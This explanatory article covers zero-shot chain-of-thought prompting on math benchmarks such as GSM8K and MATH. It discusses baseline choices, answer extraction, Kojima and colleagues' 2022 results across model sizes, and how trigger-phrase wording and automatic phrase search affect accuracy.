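# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting and mathematical reasoning across model families

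## How a gain from step-by-step prompting is measured

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to reason in writing before it answers. The user adds a short instruction, usually called a trigger phrase, to a question and supplies no worked examples. The model then writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, and gives the final answer. The usual trigger phrase is "Let's think step by step", which Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* as one prompt for every kind of reasoning task.

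Mathematics is convenient for testing step-by-step prompting because a computer can check the answers. A researcher gives a model the same problems with and without the trigger phrase and compares the scores. The run without the phrase can take several forms, and a model that seems to gain a lot when compared with one form may gain little when compared with another.

### Models, prompts and tokens

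A language model generates a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same reply each time.

A model generates each new token from all the text before it, including its own output, which is why written steps can affect the answer. Once a model has written that half of 48 is 24, it can use 24 in the next step. Mistakes carry forward in the same way. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that when a solution by the models of that time veered off course, it soon became unrecoverable.

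A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, and a few-shot prompt contains some. If the solved examples show their working, the model tends to imitate it. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in this few-shot form, and Kojima's group dropped the examples shortly afterwards. The zero-shot version consists only of the question, "A:" and the trigger phrase.

What a model does with a prompt also depends on its training. A base model only continues text, so it may answer a question or follow it with more questions. Kojima and colleagues had to cut off most of their models' output at the next "Q:" to stop them from generating further questions and answers. Instruction-tuned models, which include the chatbots most people use, have had further training in following instructions. A reasoning model has had still more training, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and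 error with a reward for success), and produces a long chain of thought before it answers, without a trigger phrase in the prompt.

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. They sent the questions for OpenAI's closed models to OpenAI, since users can reach those models only through the developer's service. They gave each OpenAI model's full, dated version name because a developer can update the model offered under the same name.

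### One problem, answered directly and in steps

Here is an easy problem from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and has forgotten how. What number should he multiply 10 by instead? The answer is 3/2, because dividing by a fraction is the same as multiplying by that fraction turned upside down.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave this problem to an open-weight, instruction-tuned model from the Qwen family. When they made it answer immediately, it answered 10 × 3/2. That expression contains the correct multiplier but equals 15, the result of the division, which the question didn't ask for. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the end of the prompt, the same model restated the problem, worked through it in 218 tokens and answered 3/2.

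Writing out the steps does not guarantee a correct answer. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) includes two written-out solutions to the same problem. One changes the division to multiplication by 3/2 and gets 15, but then includes an instruction for Remmy to multiply 10 by 15.

### The gain and its three baselines

A model's accuracy is the percentage of problems it gets right. The baseline is the condition without the trigger phrase, and the gain is the difference between the two:

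**gain = accuracy with the chain-of-thought prompt − accuracy in the baseline**

The gain is the difference in accuracy with and without the trigger phrase, measured in percentage points. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 350 of 500 problems without the phrase and 400 with it, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, a gain of 10 points. This is a net figure, because the phrase could have corrected 50 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or corrected 90 and spoiled 40. The gain can also be negative.

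The trouble starts with the 350. Researchers have obtained the baseline answer in three main ways.

In a question-only baseline, the model gets the problem with no instruction about reasoning and can respond at any length. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, supplied only the problem statement. Khan and colleagues added "Answer:" after the question, which still leaves the model free to reason.

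In a requested baseline, the evaluator asks for only the final answer, but the model can ignore this. When Ariel and colleagues asked for Remmy's answer without any working, the model still explained reciprocals, using 84 tokens and getting 3/2. Spontaneous reasoning is reasoning that a model writes out when the prompt did not ask for it, or asked it not to.

In a forced baseline, the evaluator writes the first few characters of the model's answer and stops the model a few tokens later, leaving no room for intermediate steps. The reply of 10 × 3/2 came from this condition.

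The table gives the exact wording for the Remmy problem. The question-only row follows Pushkin and colleagues, and the other rows follow Ariel and colleagues, whose prompts also ask for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

| Condition | What the evaluator adds after the problem | What the evaluator writes at the start of the reply | Limit on the reply |
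|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step." | nothing | long enough for full working |
| Question-only baseline | nothing | nothing | long enough for full working |
| Requested baseline | "Give only the final answer, without any working." | nothing | long enough for full working |
| Forced baseline | "Give only the final answer, without any working." | `\boxed{` | 16 more tokens |

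On this one problem the trigger phrase achieves nothing when the comparison is with the requested answer, which was already right. Against the forced answer it turns a wrong reply into a right one. The same thing happens with whole benchmarks. Write C for accuracy with chain of thought, R for requested accuracy and F for forced accuracy. The two gains are C − R and C − F, and the gap between them is

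**(C − F) − (C − R) = R − F**

The difference between the two gains doesn't depend on C, the accuracy with the trigger phrase, so two studies can agree exactly on C and still report very different gains. In the invented example, C is 80%, requested accuracy is 70% and forced accuracy is 30%. The gain is 10 points over requested accuracy or 50 points over forced accuracy, and the 40-point difference comes entirely from the choice of baseline.

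The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. The question-only baseline shows what the phrase adds for someone who would otherwise type only the question. The requested baseline is relevant to a company that plans to ask its model for bare answers. The forced baseline comes closest to comparing written reasoning with none, but Ariel and colleagues warn that starting a reply and cutting it short can itself change how some models answer.

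The study by Kojima and colleagues doesn't fit any of the three. They began the baseline answer with the cue "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which looks like forcing, but then allowed up to 128 tokens, enough for a short piece of working.

### Prefilling

Prefilling means writing the start of a model's reply. It works because the model continues the text it is given and has no separate record of who wrote which part. After `\boxed{`, the most likely continuation is an answer, and an explanation is very unlikely.

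An evaluator can easily write the start of a base model's reply, because the question and answer are one continuous text that the evaluator can end anywhere. Chat systems separate the user's message from the reply, so the evaluator needs access to the reply itself. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that access, but many services that host closed models do not offer it. Ariel and colleagues could include Qwen4-Max, a closed model, only because Alibaba's interface lets users write the start of the reply. Without that access, evaluators can use only the question-only and requested baselines, which makes it hard to compare open and closed models on equal terms.

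Prefilling can also be used for the step-by-step condition. Pushkin and colleagues started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", so the model continued from the phrase as if it had written it. Most users would type the phrase into their own message instead. Both are zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts, but they are not quite the same test.

### GSM8K

Most results in this field come from two benchmarks. The easier one is GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021. It has about 8,500 grade-school word problems. In a typical problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. Half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72.

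*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that contractors wrote the problems from scratch, other contractors solved them, and a problem was included if the two answers matched. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems still contain a serious error, so a perfect score may not be possible. Solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. The difficulty for a model is reading the story correctly and avoiding mistakes in the steps.

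Each answer in the dataset is a single number that follows four hash signs at the end of a worked solution. The 2021 paper gives 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, but the test file that researchers use has 1,319, so each problem is worth a little under 0.08 percentage points of accuracy.

### MATH and MATH-500

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each problem has a subject label and a worked solution with the final answer in a box.

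| Subject | Test problems | Worth of one problem, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1,187 | 0.08 |
| Intermediate algebra | 903 | 0.11 |
| Prealgebra | 871 | 0.11 |
| Precalculus | 546 | 0.18 |
| Number theory | 540 | 0.19 |
| Geometry | 479 | 0.21 |
| Counting and probability | 474 | 0.21 |

The counts come from *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), except that precalculus is corrected from 564 to 546. The original figure would make the total 5,018 instead of 5,000, so two digits were probably swapped. Because the subjects differ in size, ten answers changing from wrong to right, or the reverse, would move the counting and probability score by two points but the algebra score by less than one.

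Each problem also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, on a scale from the contest-training organisation Art of Problem Solving. Level 1 is about as hard as the first problems on the AMC 8, a contest for middle-school pupils, and level 5 is about as hard as the AIME, an invitational exam for those who did well in earlier rounds. The levels apply within a subject, so a level 5 prealgebra problem may be easier than a level 3 precalculus one.

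In one level 5 algebra problem, a car drives 120 miles at 60 miles per hour and returns by the same road, averaging 45 miles per hour for the round trip. The task is to find the return speed. The 240-mile round trip takes 5 hours and 20 minutes and the outward leg takes 2 hours, so the car covers the 120 miles back in 3 hours and 20 minutes, at 36 miles per hour. It is easy to answer 30 by mistake, because 45 is halfway between 30 and 60, but the car spends longer on the slower leg. A model that has to answer at once must get all of this right without writing it down.

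MATH-500 is a subset of 500 MATH problems that takes less compute to run than the full set. Ariel and colleagues credit it to Hunter Lightman and colleagues. Each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points. Some studies cut the set further. Ariel and colleagues kept only the 398 problems whose answer is a plain number, because those are easier to mark.

### Answer extraction

A model replies in sentences, but the marking program needs a single answer to compare with the official one. Answer extraction is the rule that picks this answer out of the reply. A bad rule can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong.

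Kojima and colleagues used a rule that picks the first number after the answer cue, so "probably 375 and 376" becomes 375. This suits GSM8K, but their code treats a number as a run of digits with an optional decimal point. If a model answered the Remmy problem with "the answer is 3/2", the code would extract 3 and mark a correct reply wrong. (They did not run it on MATH.) Ariel and colleagues used two scoring rules on MATH-500. The stricter one accepts only whole numbers, decimals and simple fractions, so a boxed answer of 1½ would count as no answer.

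Hendrycks and colleagues tried to keep formatting differences from affecting scores. Their marking program ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Pushkin and colleagues compared two rules for extracting answers on GSM8K. The first searches for the dataset's four hash signs followed by a number. The second gives the solution back to the model with a prompt for only the final number. A correct solution that never uses the hash signs fails under the first rule but can pass under the second.

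Extraction errors often affect the two conditions unequally, so they may not cancel out of the gain. A long chain of thought contains more stray numbers that can be mistaken for the answer, and it is more likely to hit the length limit before reaching the answer. A bare answer may lack the box that the rule expects. Either problem can change the measured gain even if the model's reasoning is no better or worse. Ariel and colleagues therefore scored replies a second time with a looser rule that also credits correct answers in the wrong format.

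All these rules check only the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and these still get full credit.

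## The 2022 experiment behind "Let's think step by step"

Researchers had been getting models to show their working for about five years when Kojima and colleagues tried "Let's think step by step" in the spring of 2022, mostly by training them on worked solutions or putting worked examples in the prompt. Kojima's group did neither, and accuracy still rose about fourfold on two sets of arithmetic problems. The size of that rise depends partly on how they obtained the baseline answers.

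### Written working before the phrase

An early attempt came from Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. They gathered 34,202 exam-style multiple-choice algebra problems and paid crowd workers to write about 70,000 more, all with written explanations. Researchers now use the collection as a benchmark called AQuA. The group's neural network built a hidden program that wrote the explanation word by word, did calculations along the way and then picked one of five options. It was correct 36.4% of the time. Ordinary networks scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, about what guessing would give. Those networks also wrote explanations, so the comparison shows the value of the hidden program, not of the written steps.

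Cobbe and colleagues tested whether writing out the steps helps a model solve problems. They fine-tuned (trained further) a GPT-3 model on the GSM8K problems. The model had 6 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts and the usual measure of a model's size. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write full solutions and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Some of the difference may come from a calculator that the model could use only while writing out a solution.

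A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH. They trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on equal amounts of two kinds of text: problems followed by "Final Answer:" and the answer, and problems followed by "Full Solution:" and the working. They could then choose which kind of reply the model gave by changing the cue. The model scored 6.9% when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first, which is about 80 fewer correct answers on 5,000 problems. The researchers suspected that one wrong step leads to errors in everything the model writes after it.

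Training on solutions helped a little, since a version trained only on final answers scored 6.3%. But these models could barely use correct working. Given the official solution with only the final answer missing, a 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 still solved only about 40% of the problems. The researchers expected written steps to start helping once models made fewer mistakes in them.

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) explained why writing out steps should help. A model does a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token, so if it has to answer at once, a long sum gets no more computation than a short one. The paper proposed a "scratchpad", where the model writes intermediate results before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and then gives 86.

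They also tested scratchpads on evaluating polynomials. With four solved examples in its prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters got 8.8% right when the examples showed only answers and 20.1% when they showed the working. A smaller, fine-tuned model went from 31.8% to 50.7%. Scratchpads did not always help. When the researchers trained a model on only 374 programming tasks and tested it on predicting the output of real Python programs, it scored 5% with a scratchpad and 10% without.

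The closest precursor to the 2022 phrase is "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps," which Reynolds and McDonell (2021) added to questions for GPT-3 in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They used no worked examples and did not measure how accurately GPT-3 answered with the added sentence. In their mathematical demonstration, they asked GPT-3 to find f(f(3)) when f(x) is x times x. It correctly wrote that f(3) is 9 but then concluded that f(f(3)) is 27 instead of 81.

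Their reasoning has held up better than their demonstration. They argued that if a model has to give its verdict in the first token, it can't work through the problem first, and any reasoning that follows can only justify the verdict. They also saw that free-form reasoning makes the answer hard to find, and suggested cutting the model off and inserting "Thus, the correct answer is". They credited people who had tried similar things online in 2020, including a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who talked GPT-3 through mathematics problems in dialogue.

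### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got large models to reason without further training. They wrote eight arithmetic questions with worked solutions and put them before each test question. The baseline was ordinary few-shot prompting, in which each example gives a question and its answer without the working. These examples set a pattern of answering straight away, though the model could still reason first.

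The table shows their results on GSM8K. The GPT-3 models are the instruction-tuned versions, and their sizes are the researchers' estimates.

| Model | Parameters | Bare-answer examples (%) | Worked examples (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
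| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

Small versions of Google's LaMDA and PaLM wrote fluent but illogical steps and did slightly worse than when they gave only an answer. According to Wei and colleagues, chain of thought begins to help at around 100 billion parameters, though the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained 20 points on GSM8K. The method also did little for easy questions. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on single-operation problems with or without it.

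They then used the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA to check whether something other than the reasoning could explain the gain. On GSM8K, it scored 6.5% when the examples gave only answers and 14.3% when they included chains of thought. It scored 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the reasoning, so extra tokens alone did not help. It scored 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer, and 5.4% when the examples replaced the reasoning with only an equation. The researchers thought GSM8K questions were too wordy for a model to turn straight into an equation.

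All of this relied on hand-written examples. Wei and colleagues did not report how the models performed without examples, so Kojima and colleagues set out to test this.

### Two prompts for each question

Kojima and colleagues called their method Zero-shot-CoT. It uses the model twice for each question, first to get the reasoning and then to get the answer. In one of their problems, Faye buys 2 country albums and 3 pop albums with 6 songs each, and the task is to find how many songs she bought. The steps are:

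1. A program writes "Q:", the problem, "A:" and "Let's think step by step." It sends this text to the model.
2. The model continues the text. Here it worked out 12 songs from the country albums and 18 from the pop albums, and added them to get 30.
3. The program joins the first prompt and the model's reasoning together and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". It sends the whole text back to the model.
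4. The model completes the sentence with 30, and the program takes the first number it finds there as the answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the second cue is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and the program takes the first capital letter from A to E in the model's output as the answer.

Few-shot prompting doesn't need the second prompt because every example ends with "The answer is" and a number, and the model copies the format. With no examples to copy, a model may end its reasoning in any form. The second prompt solves that problem, but it also produces an answer when the reasoning is unfinished. The GPT-3 models had 128 tokens for reasoning. In a problem about Wendy, who sells all but 3 of her 9 chocolate bars at $3 each, the model began to set up an equation and ran out of tokens in the middle of a sentence. Given the second prompt, it answered $12 instead of $18.

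The baseline used a single prompt that ended in "The answer (arabic numerals) is". The model could write some reasoning after this cue, but this would rarely have helped, because the program again took the first number after the cue. If the model had continued with "14 × 6 = 84", the program would have recorded 14. For arithmetic, the baseline therefore came close to forcing the model to answer without written reasoning.

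There was no question-only baseline, so the gains don't show how much the phrase would have helped someone who typed only the problem.

### Results on six sets of arithmetic problems

Most of the experiments used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model from OpenAI. Kojima and colleagues tested it on six sets of arithmetic problems. SingleEq and AddSub contain simple word problems that need little or no multi-step calculation. MultiArith problems require several steps, and SVAMP varies the structure of short word problems. The other two sets are GSM8K and AQuA.

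They ran everything twice, once with the cues described above and once with plainer cues, "The answer is" in the baseline and "Therefore, the answer is" after the reasoning. Figures are percentages, and gains are in percentage points.

| Set | Problems | Baseline | With phrase | Gain | Baseline, plain cue | With phrase, plain cue | Gain, plain cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 600 | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 | 22.7 | 79.3 | +56.6 |
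| GSM8K | 1,319 | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 | 12.5 | 40.5 | +28.0 |
| AQuA | 254 | 22.4 | 33.5 | +11.1 | 22.4 | 31.9 | +9.5 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 58.8 | 62.1 | +3.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | +5.0 |
| SingleEq | 508 | 74.6 | 78.0 | +3.4 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| AddSub | 395 | 72.2 | 69.6 | −2.6 | 77.0 | 74.7 | −2.3 |

The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K are far too large to be due to chance. On GSM8K the phrase added about 400 correct answers. The evidence from AQuA is weaker, because the baseline is close to the 20% expected from guessing and the gain is 28 problems. The differences on the last three sets are small, and it is hard to conclude much from them because Kojima and colleagues ran each condition once and reported no error bars. Kojima and colleagues expected the phrase to do little on SingleEq and AddSub, but counted SVAMP among the harder sets. Wei and colleagues, however, describe SVAMP's problems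 as needing only a few steps, and also found a gain of about 3 points there for this model.

Changing the answer cue raised the arithmetic baselines by up to 5 points or left them unchanged, except for a 0.1-point drop on SVAMP. The effect was much larger on StrategyQA, a non-mathematical set of yes-or-no questions on which random guessing would score about 50%. The baseline scored 12.7% with the cue "The answer (Yes or No) is", probably because the model often gave no usable yes or no, and 54.3% with "The answer is". "Let's think step by step" therefore gained 42 points over the first baseline but lost 2 against the second. Even in arithmetic, where the cue mattered much less, a very low zero-shot baseline may partly reflect a failure to answer in the right form.

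### Against few-shot prompts

Kojima and colleagues also compared the phrase with solved examples, using the eight that Wei and colleagues had written. The model is again text-davinci-002.

| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, no phrase | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| 8 examples with bare answers | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Phrase only | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| 2 examples with working | 84.8 | 41.3 |
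| 8 examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| 8 examples with working, each starting with the phrase | 92.8 | 51.5 |

Eight examples with bare answers nearly doubled accuracy on MultiArith even though they showed no reasoning. The model probably picked up from them what kind of reply to give. Reynolds and McDonell had argued in 2021 that examples mostly work this way, by pointing the model to a task it can already perform. If the few-shot prompt with bare answers is the baseline instead, the phrase's gain falls from 61 points to 45 on MultiArith and from 30 to 25 on GSM8K.

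Worked examples led to higher scores than the phrase, but on GSM8K the gain from using two of them instead was only 0.6 points. The examples also have to suit the task. The model scored 27.0% on MultiArith when its worked examples came from a set of common-sense questions, against 88.2% with arithmetic examples. The phrase doesn't have to be matched to the task, which was the main practical argument for it.

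Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, produced similar results on the harder datasets. The baseline again used an answer cue and no examples.

| Set | Baseline (%) | With phrase (%) | Gain (points) | With phrase, 40 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 25.5 | 66.1 | +40.6 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.5 | 43.0 | +30.5 | 70.1 |
| AQuA | 23.4 | 36.1 | +12.7 | 46.5 |
| SVAMP | 63.1 | 63.1 | 0.0 | 80.5 |

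The last column shows self-consistency, a method in which the model writes 40 solutions with some randomness and the most common answer is used. It added 27 points on GSM8K, almost as much as the phrase did. The baseline had one attempt instead of 40, so the last column should not be counted in the phrase's gain.

### How the reasoning went wrong

Kojima and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect replies that text-davinci-002 gave to MultiArith problems when prompted with "Let's think step by step". Of the correct replies, 47 had sound reasoning and 3 reached the right number through faulty reasoning. They did the same for the eight-example prompt, which produced only 42 incorrect replies to read.

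The two prompts led to different mistakes. With the phrase alone, the model had no worked examples to show it where a solution ends, and it sometimes kept going after solving the problem. In one problem, 15 people go to a restaurant where an adult meal costs $5 and the 8 children eat free. The model correctly worked out that the 7 adults would pay $35, then added the 8 children to get $43. In another, it found that Adam had spent $81 riding the ferris wheel, then subtracted this from the $117 he had paid for all his tickets. Five of the 50 wrong replies to the phrase contained one unnecessary step like these, compared with one of the 42 wrong replies to the eight-example prompt.

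The researchers put ten of the 50 under "others", an error category that included misreading the question, running out of tokens and never starting to reason. In one of these, 12 people are in a queue, 10 leave and 15 join. The model repeated those facts and answered 15, but the correct answer was 17.

The model was more likely to miscalculate when given worked examples. Miscalculations made up 11 of its 42 errors with the examples and 4 of its 50 errors with the phrase. The examples led the model to put several operations into one line, which it had trouble with. For 5 roses and 5 daisies at $6 each, it wrote that 5 × 6 + 5 × 6 = 60 + 30 = 90. With the phrase, it calculated the two amounts separately and got 60.

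### Model size, and why open models gained nothing

Kojima and colleagues tested the phrase on 17 models, five of them open-weight and the other twelve from OpenAI or Google. The baseline for every model was a single prompt that ended in an answer cue. The PaLM scores are for GSM8K and the rest are for MultiArith, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

| Model | Access | Parameters | Baseline (%) | With phrase (%) | Gain (points) |
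|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | open | 1.5 billion | 3.2 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| GPT-Neo | open | 2.7 billion | 3.0 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| GPT-J | open | 6 billion | 2.7 | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| T0 | open | 11 billion | 2.8 | 3.2 | +0.4 |
| OPT | open | 13 billion | 3.7 | 2.2 | −1.5 |
| GPT-3 ada | closed | 0.3 billion | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-3 babbage | closed | 1.3 billion | 1.3 | 2.2 | +0.9 |
| GPT-3 curie | closed | 6.7 billion | 1.5 | 2.3 | +0.8 |
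| GPT-3 davinci | closed | 175 billion | 3.3 | 19.0 | +15.7 |
| text-ada-001 | closed | unpublished | 3.7 | 2.0 | −1.7 |
| text-babbage-001 | closed | unpublished | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.1 |
| text-curie-001 | closed | unpublished | 4.3 | 3.3 | −1.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | closed | unpublished | 8.0 | 47.8 | +39.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | closed | unpublished | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 |
| PaLM (GSM8K) | closed | 8 billion | 2.1 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
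| PaLM (GSM8K) | closed | 62 billion | 7.0 | 10.5 | +3.5 |
| PaLM (GSM8K) | closed | 540 billion | 12.5 | 43.0 | +30.5 |

Model size could explain the whole gap between open and closed models' gains from step-by-step prompting in this experiment. The largest open model has 13 billion parameters, and every model that gained more than 4 points is a closed one from the top of its family's range. The small closed models did no better than the open ones. Curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, gained 0.8 points, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, lost 0.2, a difference of about six answers on 600 problems. The experiment can't prove that size explains the gap, because it has no large open model to compare with davinci.

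Within the closed group, the gain depends on more than size. GPT-3 davinci, a base model, gained 15.7 points, while the two instruction-tuned davinci models gained 39.8 and 61.0. OpenAI had not published their sizes, but Wei and colleagues presumed that text-davinci-002 had 175 billion parameters, the same as the base model. If that is right, further training made the phrase about four times as effective with no increase in size. Instruction tuning was not enough by itself, though, because T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, gained almost nothing.

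Results from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM suggest that a model may be able to reason in steps before "Let's think step by step" alone can get it to. The phrase raised its GSM8K accuracy by 3.5 points, while worked examples from Wei and colleagues raised it by 20.3. Their baseline differed because it included examples with bare answers, but that cannot explain much of the gap, since accuracy after prompting was 10.5% with the phrase and 29.9% with the worked examples.

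A score of 40.7% on grade-school problems was remarkable in 2022, but on the Olympiad-level problems of *MathNet* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 78.4% and GPT-5 scores 69.3%. A huge model no longer seems necessary either. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuned models and estimated that solving 80% of GSM8K would take 10<sup>16</sup> parameters. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on synthetic problems with solutions written as Python code, reached 68.2%, or 81.5% when a second model chose among its attempts. This was fine-tuning, not prompting, but it shows that a model far smaller than davinci can learn to write useful steps. The 2022 threshold therefore reflected how developers trained small models at the time as well as the models' size.

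## Whether the exact wording matters

Kojima and colleagues tested 16 phrases, including "Let's think step by step", with text-davinci-002 on the 600 MultiArith problems. Nine phrases were meant to encourage reasoning, four were meant to mislead the model, and three were unrelated to the task. The baseline, the answer-cue prompt from their main experiment, scored 17.7%.

| Kind | Phrase | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
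|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | Let's think step by step. | 78.7 | +61.0 |
| Encouraging | First, | 77.3 | +59.6 |
| Encouraging | Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 | +56.8 |
| Encouraging | Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 | +54.5 |
| Encouraging | Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8 | +53.1 |
| Encouraging | Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 | +52.6 |
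| Encouraging | Let's think | 57.5 | +39.8 |
| Encouraging | Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7 | +38.0 |
| Encouraging | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 | +28.0 |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 | +1.1 |
| Misleading | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 | +1.0 |
| Misleading | Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7 | −1.0 |
| Misleading | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 | −8.4 |
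| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant | Abrakadabra! | 15.5 | −2.2 |
| Irrelevant | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 | −4.6 |

Every phrase that encouraged reasoning raised accuracy by at least 28 points, while none of the other seven raised it by more than about 1. So extra text before the answer cue does not help by itself. The model could write anything after "It's a beautiful day" and still did worse than the baseline.

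Among the encouraging phrases, the wording mattered in ways that are hard to predict. "First," came within eight problems of the best phrase, a difference that could easily be chance. Cutting "step by step" from the best phrase lowered accuracy by 21 points. Reynolds and McDonell's phrase about splitting the problem into steps came fourth.

### Letting a model search for the phrase

Kojima's group left open how to find better phrases automatically. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, had a language model propose the candidates. Their method, Automatic Prompt Engineer, works like this:

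1. A model sees some examples of a task and proposes instructions that might have produced them, 50 by default.
2. A program scores every instruction on a random sample of training examples.
3. The program keeps the best and discards the rest. It can also ask the model for variants of the survivors, though Zhou and colleagues found that this helped only slightly.
4. After more rounds on fresh samples, the program scores the few that remain on the whole training set and returns the winner.

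*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* changed its scoring method to search for a trigger phrase. It collected solutions that text-davinci-002 had written after "Let's think step by step", discarded those with wrong answers, and looked for a phrase starting with "Let's" that made the remaining solutions as probable as possible. The search therefore rewarded phrases for reproducing the correct solutions obtained with the original phrase.

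The best phrase that Zhou and colleagues found began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and added that the purpose was to make sure of the answer. It scored 82.0% on MultiArith, where "Let's think step by step" had scored 78.7%. On GSM8K it scored 43.0%, compared with 40.7% for the original phrase. The gains are about 20 and 30 problems, and chance could account for much of either.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used a feedback loop instead. One model, the optimizer, writes phrases, and another, the scorer, solves problems with them. (The same model can do both jobs.)

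1. A program gives the optimizer the 20 best phrases so far with their scores, in ascending order, along with three sample problems and a request for a new phrase that will score higher.
2. The optimizer replies eight times, which gives up to eight new phrases.
3. The scorer tries each phrase on the same 3.5% of the GSM8K training problems, about 260 of them.
4. The program adds the new phrases and scores to the list and starts again, for 200 rounds by default.
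5. At the end, the researchers test the phrases on all 1,319 test problems.

With Google's PaLM 2-L as the scorer, the search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored about 60% on the training sample. In the sixth round it found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. In round 107 it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%.

The table compares phrases on the GSM8K test set. The no-phrase figure for text-davinci-002 is Kojima's baseline with an answer cue. For the other two models it is a question-only baseline.

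| Phrase | text-davinci-002 (%) | PaLM 2-L (%) | text-bison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 10.4 | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| Let's solve the problem. | not reported | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| Let's think step by step. | 40.7 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues' phrase | 43.0 | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| Best phrase from Yang and colleagues' search | not reported | 80.2 | 68.5 |

No phrase was best for every model. The one that Zhou's group found scored 2.3 points higher than "Let's think step by step" on the model they had tuned it for, but 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L. The best phrase for PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", and the best for text-bison was "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", placed after the question. A paragraph of about 50 words that GPT-4 wrote for text-bison scored 62.7%, lower than "Let's think step by step".

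Yang and colleagues reported whichever phrase did best on the test set for each pair of models, which slightly inflates the search's results. That bias is too small to explain the 8.4-point lead on PaLM 2-L, which amounts to about 110 problems.

"Let's think step by step" also helped the two Google models by different amounts. It raised accuracy by 37.8 points for PaLM 2-L, a base model, where the phrase opened the reply. It raised accuracy by only 7.6 points for text-bison, an instruction-tuned model that had the phrase in its question and already solved over half the problems with no phrase.

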